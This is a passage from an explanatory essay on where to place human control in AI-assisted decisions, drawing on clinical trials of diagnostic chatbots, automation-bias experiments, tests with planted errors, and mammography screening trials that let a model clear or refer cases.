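| Messages the reviewing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Cases in which edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

A rater found some advice in six of g-AMIE's 60 interviews but considered none of it definite. In one, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Whether that counts as individual advice is debatable. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from older conversations, they agreed on 80%. Advice given in the interview matters because a patient who acts on it is following advice that no physician has authorised.

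Averaged over all the groups, the reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the sections. In g-AMIE's drafts, they found such reasons most often in the plan, in half of the cases. They added tests or more urgent care, removed invented details, and shortened the text, sometimes by deleting the model's justification for its diagnoses. Review took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study, but this saving is approximate because the two times come from different studies.

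Physicians' edits to g-AMIE's drafts improved the diagnoses in four cases, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. Independent raters thought that the physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. As possible explanations, Vedadi and colleagues point out that the physicians had no training in the task and may have been editing with billing or other clinicians in mind. A good draft also has more room to get worse than to improve.

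### Why g-AMIE is a hard case

A physician formally controls the decision stage, because the system sends no diagnosis or plan until the physician authorises it. But the physician starts from a finished diagnosis, plan and letter to the patient. The physician can accept these in one action, whereas rejecting them commits someone to another consultation. In interviews, reviewers asked for other choices, such as phoning the patient or ordering a test directly, and described editing as mentally demanding.

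The 93.3% acceptance rate does not show whether these physicians were really deciding, because it includes both reviewers who agreed with a good draft after careful thought and those who skimmed and accepted it. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed either drafts with deliberate errors or a group of physicians who worked from the history alone, and the trial had neither.

Hiding a model's draft diagnoses from its reviewers could harm patients if the model diagnoses better than they do. Independent raters judged the overall result good in 68.3% of cases with g-AMIE, compared with 35.0% and 43.3% for the two human groups, and by an automated rating g-AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases. This is a serious argument for g-AMIE's design, but it depends on the model's accuracy, so it gives little support to builders who have just recorded that they cannot show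 their model to be safe at the decision stage. For them, the design is close to full automation with a reviewer attached, because any error the reviewer misses reaches the patient as a diagnosis or a treatment.

### A version that passes on only the history

The structure of g-AMIE's note makes it easy to specify an earlier stopping point. The physician would receive the transcript, the patient's account and the measurements, but the system would hide the assessment, plan and draft message or not generate them. The physician would then have to make the diagnosis, which would use up some of the time saved.

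A small Japanese trial made nearly this comparison with an older system. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians 16 written cases, each with a history that software had taken from a real patient. Half the physicians also saw the software's ten most likely diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the correct diagnosis in eight of them.

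| Cases | Correct with history and list | Correct with history only |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| The eight with the correct diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| The eight without it | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Overall, the list made no difference. It seemed to help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, though neither difference was statistically significant. Among physicians who saw the list, 14.8% of answers consisted entirely of wrong diagnoses taken from it.

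These figures allow a rough estimate of when a list is worth showing. If the list contains the correct diagnosis in a share $q$ of cases, showing it changes physicians' accuracy, in percentage points, by about

$$11.4\,q - 7.9\,(1 - q)$$

The gain is zero at $q \approx 0.41$. At $q = 0.5$, the share in the trial, it is about 2 points, and at $q = 0.9$ it is more than 9. The estimate is crude, because it uses two uncertain differences and treats all mistakes as equally serious. Still, it shows why the best stage for the model to stop at can change as models improve. In *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, a field study of a similar history-taking system, only half of the top-ten lists contained the correct diagnosis, but newer systems do far better.

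One of them is AMIE, the system from which Google developed g-AMIE. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The researchers set the stopping point between assessment and plan. They gave doctors the transcript, a summary and the possible diagnoses before the appointment, but withheld AMIE's management plan for later comparison. The results give some support to that choice, since independent raters found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. However, the doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record.

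Even with the formal plan withheld, AMIE's suggestions could reach the doctor through the transcript or the patient. AMIE told patients the possible diagnoses and, if they asked, described next steps that their doctor might want to discuss. In 57% of the 44 surveys from doctors who had been able to read the material, the doctor reported that the conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did. The physicians who supervised the chats warned of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the changes were for the better.

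The best evidence against strong steering comes from a much larger Chinese trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients and sent specialists a report with a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. In the trial, which covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used PreA by themselves. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes specialists wrote after reading a PreA report from those they wrote without one. Diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly either.

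This makes wholesale copying unlikely. It is weaker evidence against specialists occasionally adopting a wrong suggestion, because a few such cases would hardly change the general character of the notes. The specialists spent only about 15 seconds on each report, which may also have limited its influence. Yet of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named the diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, more than named the history.

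### How a history can steer the decision

A patient history reflects the model's judgement even when it contains no diagnosis. In the second phase of its interview, g-AMIE chooses questions to test the diagnoses it has already identified as possible. If these never include a blood clot, it may never ask about a swollen leg, and the physician will read a history that looks complete but gives no reason to suspect a clot.

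The summary adds another layer of selection. In *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, Sorin and Klang (2026) cite a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, summarised 100 emergency department notes and left out clinically relevant information in 47% of them. They also warn that small changes of wording could turn a worry into a finding, for example if a patient's remark "I think this is anxiety" became "symptoms caused by anxiety". In one note, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then cited the absence of that pain as a reason to think an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. Deleting the assessment from that note would have removed the bad argument, but the symptom would still have been missing.

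People take incomplete histories too, and in the g-AMIE trial they covered fewer of the examiners' listed warning symptoms than the model did. The risk of omissions is therefore a stronger reason to keep the original material available and let patients correct the summary than to stop using models for interviews. A transcript only helps if the physician has time to read it.

### Questions for testing a cut

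Builders can use the following questions to examine a proposed stopping point for the model. They can answer the first four using only the design documents and a sample of outputs, but the last two require an experiment.

1. **Does anything the person receives name or imply an action?** Default settings, urgency labels and draft letters all count. In g-AMIE, the plan and the message do.
2. **What did the model leave out?** Someone should compare a sample of summaries with the full source material and count the omissions that could have changed a decision.
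3. **Can the person reach a different decision with the time and choices available?** If disagreeing takes ten minutes and the schedule allows three, the model has in effect made the decision.
4. **Can the model's conclusion arrive by another route?** A patient may repeat it, or the order of a worklist may reveal it.
5. **What happens when the model is wrong?** Testers can plant errors in simulated cases and compare the results with those of people who saw no model output. Accuracy averaged over all cases can hide the effect, as it did in the Japanese trial.
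6. **What does an earlier cut cost?** Testers can randomly assign some staff to receive only the raw findings, then compare their errors and time with those of staff who receive the assessment as well. If the first group makes fewer serious errors, the builders should move the cut earlier. If it makes more, they have evidence for passing on the assessment, at least for the version of the model they tested.

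## Keeping the person's decision their own

Stopping the model before the decision stage leaves the choice to a person, but that person may do little more than sign. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported an extreme case at the US health insurer Cigna. A program called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If a claim did not match, a company doctor had to sign the denial. Doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files, rejecting more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the program sped up payments for routine care.

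The doctors were qualified to judge these claims and had the authority to pay them. But they spent no time judging them, and without the file they had only the program's result to rely on. PxDx was a simple matching program, but staff could treat a machine-learning model's output the same way.

For a person to control a decision in more than name, five conditions have to hold:

1. The person can inspect evidence that has not come through the model.
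2. There is enough time to inspect it.
3. The person is competent to decide without the model.
4. The person has the authority to disagree.
5. Disagreeing costs the person no more than agreeing, whether in effort, delay or blame.

### Evidence, time and competence

Designers often try to meet the first condition by having the model explain itself. But the explanation comes from the same model and can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, participants followed wrong suggestions more often when the AI wrote out its reasoning. Highlighting passages in the original text had no significant effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people who saw richer displays of AI advice agreed with it more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Explanations may help more if readers can check them against the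 original material, as *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* concluded for chest X-rays.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants made estimates from pathology images and then saw an AI's estimate. On average, they moved about halfway towards it, whether that made their answer better or worse. The AI's influence appeared to be stronger under time pressure.

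Competence gives some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
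|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a sharper difference between experience levels. Nine readers assessed scans on which an AI had marked a nonexistent bulge in a brain artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times, but each group contributed only 30 readings per condition. In the mammography results, even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions, which is a reason not to rely on seniority alone.

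### Authority, cost and the Allegheny call screeners

The last two conditions concern the organisation more than the individual. The g-AMIE reviewers had full authority to reject a draft, but doing so meant someone had to hold another consultation. Organisations can also deliberately make disagreement harder by requiring a written reason or a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also discourages correct ones.

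Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a rule of this kind for the call screeners at its child-welfare hotline, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records on the family to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the report a mandatory investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

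A software fault then gave the tool some wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They also caught many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher and 15% of the others.

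This is unusually good evidence because experienced staff were deciding real cases and did not know that anyone would study the errors. But a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the model's intended output, and the intended score could itself have misjudged the family. Screeners also still investigated most of the reports that had the label by mistake, and below the highest scores they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates.

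De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners could listen to the call and look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had time to do so, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. These reasons match the first three conditions, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show which of them mattered. New staff who have only worked with the score might do worse.

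Ben Green and Yiling Chen found less encouraging results in experiments on pretrial release, in which people judged the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. Risk scores did not make these judgements reliable, because participants were poor at judging when to trust the score and when to trust themselves. The participants were lay people who lacked the screeners' training and access to records, so the two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that being allowed to override a score does little for people who have no independent basis for doing so.

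### Advice before, after or on request

Builders can also choose whether to show the model's output at the start, after the person has recorded a first judgement, or only on request. An early answer may anchor the person's judgement, while a late one may come after they have stopped thinking about the case.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the first two orders in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image. The other eight saw the results only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

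When the AI marked a finding as present, 71% of the diagnoses in the first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the second. For findings that experts rarely disagree on, the researchers separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with advice first | 96% | 62% |
| Accuracy with advice after a first judgement | 94% | 66% |

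Judging first seemed to protect the radiologists from some of the AI's errors, but also to make them benefit less from its correct advice. Because the AI was usually right, the two groups had almost the same overall accuracy, 91% and 90%. The groups were small, and the difference between them when the AI was wrong could be due to chance. Recording a first judgement did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds, revising only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI had disagreed.

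Physicians were more willing to revise in a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the system's diagnoses first. The other group answered alone, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then had to keep or revise those answers. The system produced a table of agreements and disagreements, with comments on each diagnosis.

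| Measure | Advice first | Advice after own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The second group had scored 75% before seeing the advice. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant. But physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. In the second group, advice raised the score for these items in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The table of disagreements may have made revision easier for these physicians than for the radiologists, who saw only marks and confidence levels.

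The model in the trial was supposed to analyse each case independently, but in the second group it had already read the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% in the other. The model was probably repeating some of the physician's diagnoses rather than reaching them independently. To avoid this, the software should run the model on the case alone, store the result, and reveal it after the person has answered.

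The physicians' average scores and times don't show what happens when advice is bad. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with 240 trainee teachers in which half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. Participants who made their own judgment before seeing the recommendations were less likely to be misled, but they also had a separate review step, so the benefit may not come from the order alone.

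The evidence on giving advice only on request is thinner. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier work in which it reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but made decisions slower. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants asked for advice much less often when money depended on their answers. In a follow-up with 853 people, the advice was shown automatically. Across the experiments, participants were more likely to override the AI when money was at stake, but they were still less willing to admit uncertainty than without advice. This is a drawback in a clinic, where "I don't know" may lead to a specialist referral. Another weakness of advice on request is that people are unlikely to ask for it when they are wrong but feel sure.

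When nobody has shown a model to be safe, asking for the person's judgement before showing the model's advice is the better default. This order appears to limit the damage from wrong advice, and it records what the person thought independently. The case for showing advice first strengthens as evidence of the model's accuracy accumulates.

People also have to follow the planned order of steps in practice. In the German screening programme, Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists looked at the model's "normal" tags before reading and used them to decide which examinations to open in the AI-supported viewer. When they did, a later alert could not count as a check on a judgement made without the model.

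Another arrangement removes the need for people to weigh advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person breaks the tie. In every dataset the researchers examined, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, because people could not distinguish right advice from wrong well enough. The outcome always matches a choice that some person made, so the stage can remain human-controlled, but every disagreement takes up a second person's time.

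### What people and models achieve together

The largest summaries of such experiments show mixed results for human review. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' $g$ to express the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone ($g = -0.23$).

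Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). In one set of experiments they cite, an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

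The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. The pattern is similar. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.35$). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

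The relevant alternative to a fallback design is existing practice, which the combination of person and AI usually outperforms. The AI working alone is not an available option, because nobody has shown that it is safe. The negative figures are therefore not an argument against human-controlled stages here, even if they show that people get in the way. The 2024 analysis makes the same allowance for settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

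The positive figures do not show that people catch dangerous errors. Someone who agrees with a good model more often will score better on average, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. This may explain why the 2026 analysis found larger gains when the AI gave explanations, although other experiments found that explanations did not help people recognise wrong advice.

### Complacency beside a reliable tool

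In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to watch for its mistakes. The person may be unable to judge the machine's decisions, and few people can stay alert for long when almost nothing goes wrong.

According to this argument, relying on people to supervise a machine-learning tool becomes more dangerous as the tool improves, up to a point. People stay alert when a tool often fails but stop checking when it is nearly always right, especially if they have other work to attend to. The danger fades only when the tool is so much more reliable than a human expert that a lapse in checking hardly matters. Experience reduces the problem, as the mammography experiment showed, but neither practice nor briefings about the risk seem to remove it. Adding a second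 supervisor may not help either, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task.

The argument leads to three possible remedies. The first is to wait until the tool is clearly better than people, which doesn't help builders who cannot show that it is. The second is to use a visibly imperfect tool that supplies information people could not gather themselves, because staff who often see a tool fail are less likely to defer to it. The risk is that later versions improve and staff become complacent again without anyone noticing.

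The third remedy is to divide the task so the person has real decisions to make and the software handles only the parts it does almost perfectly. Some evidence supports this. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though other differences between the experiments might explain the improvement. In their 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

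The Allegheny screeners are a partial counterexample, since they used a fairly accurate tool and kept questioning it. Forecasts may be less prone to the problem than diagnoses, because people expect some forecasts to be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnostic tasks, while research on forecasting has more often found people unwilling to trust algorithms.

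Managers can also hold staff accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, which reduced automation bias in an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in 2000. Another option is to insert deliberate errors so that staff have a reason to keep checking. Managers can also use these errors to measure whether human control is working.

### A test with planted errors

The 2026 review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* quotes a definition of good reliance on AI as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. It distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A test therefore needs to measure both how often people override the system when it is wrong and how often they override it when it is right.

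Suppose a team prepares 400 past cases with known answers and replaces the model's output with a plausible error in 40 of them. Two reviewers then decide all 400.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 40) | 24 (60%) | 4 (10%) |
| Right outputs overridden (of 360) | 18 (5%) | 36 (10%) |
| All overrides (of 400) | 42 (10.5%) | 40 (10%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 55 points | 0 points |

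Reviewer B's overrides are unrelated to the errors, but a manager who looked only at total overrides would think that the reviewers were equally independent. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% margin of error around Reviewer A's 55 points is about 15 points either way, so small differences between reviewers mean little.

The rates also allow an estimate of the effect of review in service. If the model is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, Reviewer A will override 60 of its 100 errors, but also 495 of its 9,900 correct outputs. If each case has only two possible answers and each mistake counts equally, review raises the number of mistakes from 100 to 535. Review is worthwhile only if letting a model error through does more than about eight times as much harm as wrongly overriding a correct output. This may well be true if the error is a missed cancer and the override leads to another scan, but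 it may not be if the override leads to surgery.

Real differences can be much smaller than Reviewer A's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, on questions where confidence was low. If every other response counts as an override, they overrode 23% of right suggestions and 39% of wrong ones, a difference of 16 points. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the correct answer only 28.9% of the time, so the test should also record whether each override led to the right decision.

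Several details affect the result:

- **The errors should resemble the model's own.** Obvious mistakes make reviewers look better than they are. The chest X-ray experiment used wrong recommendations that were plausible enough to require checking.
- **Reviewers should not know how many errors there are or where.** A test with 10% errors will probably still make them more alert than a service with 1%. Starting with a run of correct outputs, as Dratsch and colleagues did, makes the test more realistic.
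- **Some reviewers should decide the same cases without the model.** Otherwise the team cannot tell whether a missed error came from deference or from a case that was simply hard.
- **No planted error should reach a patient or customer.** Past cases are the safest material. If the team uses live cases to observe normal working conditions, someone has to correct each planted error before the decision takes effect.

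If the difference between the rates is small, the team can repeat the test with one condition changed, such as by doubling the time per case, giving reviewers the original records, or asking for their first judgement before showing them the model's output. If the result improves, the working process had probably failed to meet that condition. If no change helps, the reviewers' signatures are not evidence that a model error alone cannot cause harm.

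## Letting the model decide only some cases or only in one direction

Letting a model decide can be unsafe in only some cases. The model may be reliable on most mammograms but not on those from one make of machine, or its errors in one direction may do serious harm while those in the other do little. Keeping a person in charge of every decision may then be more cautious than the evidence requires.

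Two designs fall between full automation and human control. Under deferral, the model decides the cases it handles reliably and passes the others to a person. Under one-directional authority, the model may take only the less harmful of two actions, such as approving an insurance claim but never refusing one. Both designs let some decisions take effect without anyone checking them, so the builders need evidence that full automation is safe for those decisions.

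### The rule for passing a case on

Let $L_m(x)$ be the expected loss if the model decides a case with features $x$, $L_h(x)$ the expected loss if a person decides it, and $c$ the cost of the person's time. The model should pass the case on when

$$L_m(x) > L_h(x) + c$$

In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to several experts who can also receive extra information at a cost. The case should then go to the combination of expert and information with the lowest expected total cost.

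In an invented example, having two radiologists read a mammogram counts as a loss of 1 unit, a missed cancer as 2,000 and a needless recall as 10. The radiologists miss 20% of cancers and recall 4% of healthy women. If a woman has cancer with probability $p$, the expected loss is $2{,}000p$ if she is cleared without a reading and $400p + 0.4(1-p) + 1$ if the radiologists read her mammogram.

| Probability of cancer | Model clears her | Radiologists read | Better choice |
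|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.40 | 1.48 | Model clears her |
| 1 in 500 | 4.00 | 2.20 | Pass the case on |

The two costs are equal at about 1 in 1,140. If a missed cancer counted for twice as much, they would be equal at about 1 in 2,290, so setting these values is a safety decision.

Developers can also train a model specifically to decide only some cases, though most train it as if it would decide all of them. In *Regression Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2019) instead chose the model's parameters and the cases to hand over to humans at the same time, minimising the sum of human errors on those cases and model errors on the rest. In their experiments, the algorithm handed over the cases on which the model would have made its largest errors. Training a model this way does little to make it accurate on the cases handed over, so it should not be used to decide them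 when staff are short.

### Confidence that is wrong where it matters

The rule works only if the estimated probabilities are right. Suppose the model in the example gives a woman a 1 in 5,000 chance of cancer when her true chance is 1 in 500. It will clear her, and the expected loss will be 4.00 instead of 2.20. Because the estimate is so low, nobody will look at her images and discover the mistake.

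RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from a society of radiologists, describes a Dutch simulation in which a model decided only some mammograms. Sarah Verboom, who led the work, said that "deep neural networks tend to be overconfident in their predictions", so her team gave the model a separate measure of uncertainty. When they simulated its use on past examinations, the model decided the 38% of cases in which its measured uncertainty was low, and radiologists double read the rest. Recall and cancer detection rates stayed almost the same as with ordinary double reading. Among the cancers that radiologists had originally found, the model would have confidently cleared one, an early cancer that the first of the two radiologists had also missed.

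The Dutch team set and tested its thresholds on data from the same screening unit. Thresholds can work less well when the equipment changes. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) simulated a model deciding alone on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. With one threshold for all machines, it missed 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found. Twelve of the 16 were on Philips images, which made up only a quarter of the total. The model gave these images much lower scores, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between the women. With a separate threshold for each machine, it still missed eight of the 33 Philips cancers.

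Thresholds can also go out of date. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's model at 12 London sites without letting it influence any decision, using a threshold they had set on data from 2016. In about the first two weeks, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. It still ranked examinations by risk as well as before, so only the threshold was out of date. The excess recalls made the problem obvious quickly, but a shift in the other direction would cause missed cancers without a similar early signal.

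In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) seek a stronger guarantee, a statistical upper limit on the cancer rate among dismissed examinations. They trained a model to keep cancers away from the dismissal threshold and required it to leave 98% of cancers for human reading. It could then dismiss 19.7% of examinations in a Canadian dataset and 14.3% in another from the United States and Australia.

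Even for these cautious dismissals, the upper limit on the cancer rate among dismissed cases is loose. The Canadian dataset had 5,997 cases, so the model dismissed about 1,200. If none of those women had cancer, the 99% upper limit would still be about $4.6/1{,}200$, or 1 in 260. To bring the limit below the 1 in 1,140 of the invented example, the team would need about 5,300 dismissed cases with no cancers.

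### No reader or one reader: the trials in Córdoba and Sweden

The trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, tested deferral in a working screening programme in Córdoba, Spain. According to OncoDaily, the Transpara software scored each of 31,301 women's examinations from 1 to 10. It cleared those scoring 1 to 7 and left the rest for radiologists to double read with its help. Radiologists also double read every examination without the model, so no woman in the trial depended on an automatic clearance.

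The Swedish MASAI trial used the same version of Transpara but left every decision to people, and a second radiologist read only the examinations that scored 10. Researchers randomly assigned women to this process or to ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the numbers of cancers, recalls and readings.

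| | Córdoba, double reading | Córdoba, with the model | Sweden, double reading | Sweden, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 31,301 | The same 31,301 | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 (63.6% fewer) | 109,692 | 61,248 (44.2% fewer) |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

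In Córdoba, radiologists read 36.4% of examinations under the new strategy, and detection and recall both rose by about 15%. The investigators had set a limit in advance: neither result could be more than 5% worse than with double reading. According to OncoDaily, detection met this limit but recall did not. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that recall met it too, but a relative rise of 14.8% is well over 5%.

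The higher detection rate is not evidence that automatic clearance is safe. The only decision the model could make alone was to clear a woman, so every additional cancer came from the examinations that radiologists read with its help. In those examinations, radiologists found 54 cancers that ordinary double reading had missed. The new strategy missed 24 that double reading had found, including 11 in women the model had cleared without a reading. If radiologists had also read the low-risk examinations, the programme might have found those 11 too.

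Nine of the 11 cancers were in examinations that used tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, although fewer than half of the women were examined this way. A programme could let the model clear only ordinary mammograms, but it should test that restriction on new cases, because 11 are too few to establish a pattern.

The true number of missed cancers may also be higher, since the trial could count only those that at least one of the two strategies found. It also could not compare interval cancers, because each woman had the benefit of both strategies. The Swedish trial made that comparison, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer rate with the model was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The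 upper limit was just within the 20% increase that the researchers had agreed to tolerate. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the model and 73.8% with double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

These results support having only one radiologist read a low-risk mammogram, but they do not support leaving out radiologists entirely. Gommers told ecancer that the study did not support replacing staff with AI. The study also covered only one type of mammography machine, which is an important limit given the Swiss findings.

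Having one reader check each cleared examination in Córdoba would have added 19,917 readings and reduced the saving in readings from 63.6% to about 32%. A programme with a severe shortage of radiologists might find that hard to accept. But the larger saving depends on clearing examinations without a reader, and there is no comparison of interval cancers for that part of the design.

### Authority in one direction

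Córdoba's model had authority only to clear women, which is the more dangerous direction if a woman has cancer. One-directional designs normally give the model the safer decision and leave the more dangerous one to people. Cigna's PxDx program, for example, could have paid every claim that matched its rules and sent each mismatch to a doctor with the file and time to read it. A wrong payment costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. Some laws allow only people to make refusals.

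*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical version tested in Stockholm. After radiologists had cleared a woman's mammogram, a model could select her for a trial of an additional MRI scan. The model could not cancel a recall. Women with scores in the top 6.9% were invited, and the researchers randomly assigned those who accepted to have a scan or not.

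Of the 559 women scanned, 464 had nothing suspicious on the scan. Doctors took biopsies from 71 others and found cancer in 36 of them. The remaining 24 had suspicious scans but no biopsy, and doctors scheduled repeat scans for them over the next two years. These results are interim, and the trial needs 27 months of follow-up to answer its main question, whether the scans reduce advanced cancer.

An action that looks harmless for one patient can do considerable harm when a model takes it often. A needless recall causes anxiety and sometimes a biopsy. In Córdoba, the model-supported strategy led to about 220 more recalls than double reading, about 190 of them for women without cancer. That is about six needless recalls for each of the 30 additional cancers detected. In Sweden, the group with the model had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, so needless recalls hardly increased. The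 programmes differ in too many ways to compare the designs fairly, but the Swedish result shows that detecting more cancers need not cause many more false alarms.

Finding some of the additional cancers may not benefit patients. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose by 35% in Córdoba and from 45 to 68 cases in Sweden. Some of these would never have caused symptoms, so finding them can lead to unnecessary surgery. About half of the Swedish increase was in high-grade cancers, which are more likely to become dangerous.

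Automatic approvals raise similar problems outside medicine. A loan approved in error may leave the borrower with a debt they cannot repay. Applicants may also learn which details get an application approved automatically and adjust their forms, so the error rate can rise after launch.

A model that decides in only one direction can also influence decisions in the other. If staff know that the model approves every sound claim, each claim that reaches them carries an implied recommendation to refuse it. A long queue can also delay claims so much that they are in effect refused. One precaution is to give staff a random sample of claims that the model would have approved, mixed in with the rest, without telling them which they are. If staff refuse many of these, either the model approves too readily or the staff have started to treat every referred claim as suspect.

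### Which safety objectives survive in the automated part

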